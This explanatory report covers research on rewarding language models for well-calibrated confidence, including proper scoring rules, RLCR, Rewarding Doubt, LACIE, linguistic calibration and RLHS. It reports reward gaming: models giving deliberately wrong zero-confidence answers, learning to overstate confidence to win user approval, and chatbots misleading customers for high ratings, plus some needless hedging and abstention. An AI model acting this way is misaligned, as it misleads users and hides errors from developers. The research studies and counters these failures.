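Comparisons on flagged conversations may also favour newer models. Suppose an old and a new model each get 10 percent of questions wrong, but not the same ones. If the test contains only questions that the old model got wrong, the new model will look far better even though the two are equally accurate. OpenAI drew the flagged conversations from users of its earlier models, so this could explain some of the reported improvement.

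### Errors that nobody reported

Checking disputed answers can't reveal errors that users accepted. In the example of 100 answers, users approved 18 of the 30 wrong ones, so a developer who checked every rejection would still miss most of the errors. The missed errors would also tend to be the most convincing. Training that corrected only the errors users had noticed would reduce complaints and make the model look almost faultless, while leaving those 18 answers wrong.

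To find such errors, developers have to check some of the approved answers. This takes more work, since 19 answers chosen at random from the 81 approved ones would contain only about four errors. But the checks would show how often approved answers are wrong and, combined with the checks on rejected answers, would give an estimate of t and f.

Tests on ordinary conversations don't depend on users noticing mistakes. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 4.8 percent of responses from the reasoning version of GPT-5 contained at least one major incorrect claim, compared with 22.0 percent for o3 and 20.6 percent for GPT-4o. A random sample like this contains fewer errors than the same number of flagged conversations, but it can include errors that users missed, such as the wrong dissertation title that the librarian approved.

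## Rewards that pay for well-judged confidence

Checking answers gives a developer more accurate labels, but a model rewarded for correct answers still gets the same reward for a lucky guess as for something it knew. Several methods therefore base the reward on the confidence the model states, the conclusion a listener draws from its wording, or the outcome after a user acts on its advice.

### Proper scoring rules

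A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score. It is *proper* if people can't improve their average score by stating a probability other than the one they believe. The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) build this score into a reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a paper presented at ICLR 2026. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and earns

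reward = y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The table shows what the model earns for an answer that is 60 percent likely to be right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If p is the probability that the answer is right and q is the stated confidence, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². It is highest when q equals p. That maximum is p², so the model also gets more reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. "I don't know" is equivalent to an answer with zero confidence and gets zero reward. The reward therefore still favours guessing, but it also favours telling the user how uncertain the guess is.

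A fixed penalty for wrong answers sets a single confidence threshold for answering. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows that the reward above covers every such threshold. Suppose a program shows an answer only if its stated confidence is at least c. The program scores a shown answer 1 − c if it is right and −c if it is wrong, and scores an answer it doesn't show 0. Averaging this score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 and doubling the result gives the reward above.

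Not every scoring rule encourages calibration. The absolute difference between confidence and outcome is similar to the Brier score, but if an answer is 60 percent likely to be right, the model minimises this difference on average by claiming certainty. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that some newer confidence rewards are not proper either, so they don't necessarily encourage calibration.

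Even a proper scoring rule can fail if it is the whole reward, because a model can score perfectly by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, its accuracy fell to zero.

Adding a point for each correct answer removes the incentive to give deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence under the Brier score, but not always under the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score is log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. Even with the added point, an answer that is 60 percent likely to be right earns at most −0.07 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence. In a test where a model had to predict the next draw from five options, training with the logarithmic score taught it to give an invalid answer with zero confidence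 nearly every time. Training with the Brier score gave 34 percent accuracy. The logarithmic score did not have this effect on ordinary factual questions, so the danger depends on how uncertain the model usually is.

### Training on stated confidence

Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of those paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence. A program checked each answer against a stored one.

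The table compares RLCR with ordinary training on correctness, using calibration error (lower is better) and discrimination (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

| | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination | Six other tests: accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
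| Correctness only, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR barely reduced accuracy on HotpotQA and greatly improved calibration. Discrimination matters too, because a model that was right 62 percent of the time could have a calibration error of zero by stating 62 percent confidence in every answer, and users would then have no way to know from its confidence which answers to doubt.

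The improvement carried over only partly to new tasks. An average gap of 0.21 is still large, and the model sometimes assigned high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. The gain was also smaller with a newer model, Qwen3-8B, whose calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.36 after ordinary training and 0.23 after RLCR.

The reward mattered more than the written analysis of uncertainty. Asking the model trained only on correctness to write such an analysis reduced its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without one. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that in this kind of training a model learns only from the confidence values it states, so one that nearly always says 95 percent will seldom learn that 40 percent would have earned a higher reward. *RL-ARC*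 (2026) extends the same reward by also using the confidence a model expresses in its reasoning.

In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained only the model's statement of confidence. The model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, answers a trivia question. The answer is then fixed, and the model states its confidence from 0 to 10, which earns a reward based on the logarithmic score. Because the reward can't affect the answer, the model can't learn to answer wrongly on purpose for a higher reward. The researchers trained it on TriviaQA and also tested it on medical exam questions (MedQA) and everyday reasoning (CommonsenseQA).

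| | Calibration error | Discrimination | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.346 → 0.023 | 0.586 → 0.859 | 63.1% → 63.1% |
| MedQA | 0.448 → 0.115 | 0.508 → 0.665 | 50.7% → 51.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.282 → 0.293 | 0.543 → 0.639 | 68.6% → 71.6% |

The model became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones on all three tests, but its calibration error on CommonsenseQA did not improve. Damani and colleagues tried a similar method with the Brier score on their own model. It preserved accuracy, but discrimination on HotpotQA was 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. They suggest that learning to answer and to judge the answer at the same time may help with both.

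### What happens if verdicts replace known answers

Both methods require knowing whether each answer was correct. A developer without that information might use the user's verdict for y instead. The proof by Damani and colleagues covers any yes-or-no signal, so it also shows that the model would then learn to state the probability that users will approve.

In the earlier example of a confident style, an answer that was right half the time had an expected approval of 0.775, so the model would learn to state 77.5 percent confidence. That figure would match users' approval exactly but overstate the answer's accuracy by 27.5 percentage points. The model would also learn to give this answer over the more accurate plain one, because the highest average reward for an answer is the square of its approval probability, which is 0.60 for the confident answer and 0.52 for the plain one.

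The earlier correction for known error rates would turn the stated 77.5 percent back into 50 percent only if the developer used the rates for the confident style. Using the rates for the plain style would give 79 percent.

Another problem arises if users see the model's stated confidence, q, before they judge the answer. A scoring rule is proper only if the forecast doesn't influence the outcome, and people tend to trust answers that sound sure. Suppose the probability of approval is 0.4 + 0.5q, whether or not the answer is right. The average reward is then 0.8q, so the model does best by always claiming certainty. Hiding the number until the user has given a verdict would remove this incentive, although the wording of the answer could still influence the user.

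### Answers that listeners judge correctly

A number is only one way to express confidence. Models also sound sure by adding details or an authoritative tone. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, therefore reward a model according to whether its wording leads a listener to the right decision. They rank the four possible results as follows:

1. The answer is right and the listener accepts it, or it is wrong and the listener rejects it.
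2. The answer is right and the listener rejects it.
3. The answer is wrong and the listener accepts it.

Mistral-7B wrote ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions, and another copy of the model played the listener. A script removed the answer from each response, so the listener had to judge by the remaining wording. A stored answer determined whether each response was correct. Pairs of responses with different ranks then served as training data for DPO.

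For the human test, five annotators accepted or rejected responses to 100 questions, and the researchers left out the questions whose answers an annotator knew.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right answers rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Total responses judged | 79 | 78 |

If the remaining responses count as wrong answers that the annotators rejected, t barely changed, from 0.84 to 0.81, while f fell from 0.76 to 0.41. Before the change, the annotators could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, and the new wording made their verdicts much more informative. The test was small, but the fall in accepted wrong answers was statistically significant.

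The trained model also began to abstain, although none of its training examples did. It abstained on 25 percent of a larger set of trivia questions, up from 1 percent before training. Most of these abstentions were sensible, since the original model was much less accurate on those questions. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the share of truthful responses rose from 27 to 55 percent, while the share of informative ones fell from 99 to 90 percent. The model's confident answers could also be rude. When asked in which month the attack on Pearl Harbor took place, it gave "Pearl Harbor. Duh." as its reason for answering "December".

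Users' verdicts could replace the simulated listener in this method, since they show which answers people accept, but the stored answers would still be needed to determine which answers are right. If approval counted as proof that an answer was right, every response would be either "right and accepted" or "wrong and rejected". Both outcomes share the top rank, so the model would have nothing to learn.

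### Text that supports accurate forecasts

An answer of several sentences may be right about one thing and wrong about another, so a single confidence level can't describe it well. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) judge a paragraph by how well it helps a reader forecast the answer to a related question. They trained Llama 2 7B in two steps.

In the first step, the model wrote several paragraphs on the same topic, and a stronger model combined them into a summary that expressed confidence in each claim according to how often it appeared. For example, if nine paragraphs in ten named the same band, the summary would give that name with 90 percent confidence. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on these summaries. This step needs no known answers, but if the model keeps repeating a mistake, the summary will present it as certain.

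The second step was reinforcement learning with known answers from TriviaQA. A model trained to act as a reader saw the paragraph and a question, and assigned probabilities to the possible answers. The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. For example, the reward is −0.29 if the paragraph leads the reader to give the right book title a probability of 75 percent, and −3.0 if the probability is only 5 percent. The logarithmic score can't encourage deliberate errors here, because it rises only when the reader gives the correct answer a higher probability.

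Human readers then made forecasts from the paragraphs, with instructions to ignore what they already knew.

| Training | Accuracy of readers' forecasts | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for factual accuracy only | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| First step (summaries) | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| Both steps | 60.1% | 0.116 |

Readers were right about as often as with a model trained only for accuracy, but they were far less overconfident. The benefit was smaller on unfamiliar material, but with simulated readers, calibration error on biomedical questions still fell from 0.620 to 0.342.

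The calibrated model's paragraphs could be tiresome to read because they hedged needlessly. Asked about tanagers, the model trained for accuracy described brightly coloured birds of forests, savannas and grasslands. The calibrated model gave a 75 percent likelihood that tanagers are brightly coloured and was "uncertain whether they are found in forests, grasslands, or other habitats". Asked about elements that share properties of metals and nonmetals, it gave a 70 percent chance that they are called metalloids, which is correct, and wrote that it was unsure which elements belonged to the group. The model trained for accuracy listed silicon, germanium and arsenic. The reward depends on one related question per paragraph, so it does little to discourage needless hedges about everything else.

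### Asking after the consequences

Users can sometimes judge an answer better once they have acted on it. A shopper who is told that a television has 8K resolution may be happy with the advice until the television arrives and turns out not to have it. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore collect the judgement after showing the judge a simulated outcome. They simulate outcomes because waiting for real purchases would be slow and letting people make bad ones would be unethical.

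In the researchers' main setting, a chatbot can see the features of three products but the customer can't. A larger language model plays the customer, who asks questions, decides what to buy and learns whether the product meets the stated requirement. It compares the chatbot's service with another attempt only after learning this. As a baseline, the researchers trained other chatbots on judgements made before the outcome was known.

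They scored the customer's real benefit from −1 to 1. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. For a suitable product, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,800 when $1,500 would have been enough scores 0.83. With immediate judgements, Llama 2 7B reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average benefit of −0.71. With hindsight judgements, satisfaction fell to 0.41 and benefit rose to 0.18.

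The researchers then had 200 people shop with chatbots based on Llama 3 8B. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning the outcome, and buyers could return the product.

| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

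The ratings before the outcome were almost identical, so a developer who looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot that served people better.

The simulated outcomes don't have to be perfect. When Llama 2 7B, the model in training, also simulated the outcomes, the average benefit was still 0.12. Liang and colleagues explain that the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. But for a question of fact, a simulator that shares the chatbot's mistake would confirm it. The simulator would need the right title to show the librarian that her catalogue record is wrong.

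Hindsight also reveals only some errors. People who bought nothing received no new information, so the study's second rating could not show when a chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. The booking assistant trained by Williams and colleagues similarly talked people out of trips. Many wrong facts also never visibly affect the person who asked.

### Requirements and costs

| Method | Known answers | Simulated person | Later outcomes | Test with people |
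|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rewarding Doubt | Yes | No | No | No |
| LACIE | Yes | Listener | No | 5 annotators |
| Linguistic calibration | Second step only | Reader | No | Yes |
| RLHS | Only to simulate outcomes accurately | Customer | Simulated | 200 participants |

None of these methods trained models on ordinary users' verdicts. The first four need questions with known answers, but these don't have to come from users. A developer could train a model to judge its confidence on trivia and hope the skill carries over to dissertation titles. The results on new tasks suggest that it would partly carry over, so the developer would still need to check some answers to users' questions.

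Under a proper scoring rule, a model loses reward for stating 60 percent confidence in something it knows, just as it does for overclaiming, so the rule itself doesn't favour hedging. Excessive caution comes from other choices. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues deliberately treat it as worse for a listener to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one. This led Llama 3 8B to abstain on 35 percent of trivia questions, up from 13 percent, and they note that such caution may not suit every use.

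Expressing uncertainty also makes responses longer. RLCR responses to HotpotQA averaged 249 tokens, compared with 92 for the model trained only on correctness. Leaving out the written analysis cut the RLCR average to 113. A developer could hide the analysis and show only the confidence, or show a warning only when confidence is low. But later training on thumbs-up clicks could remove these expressions of uncertainty.
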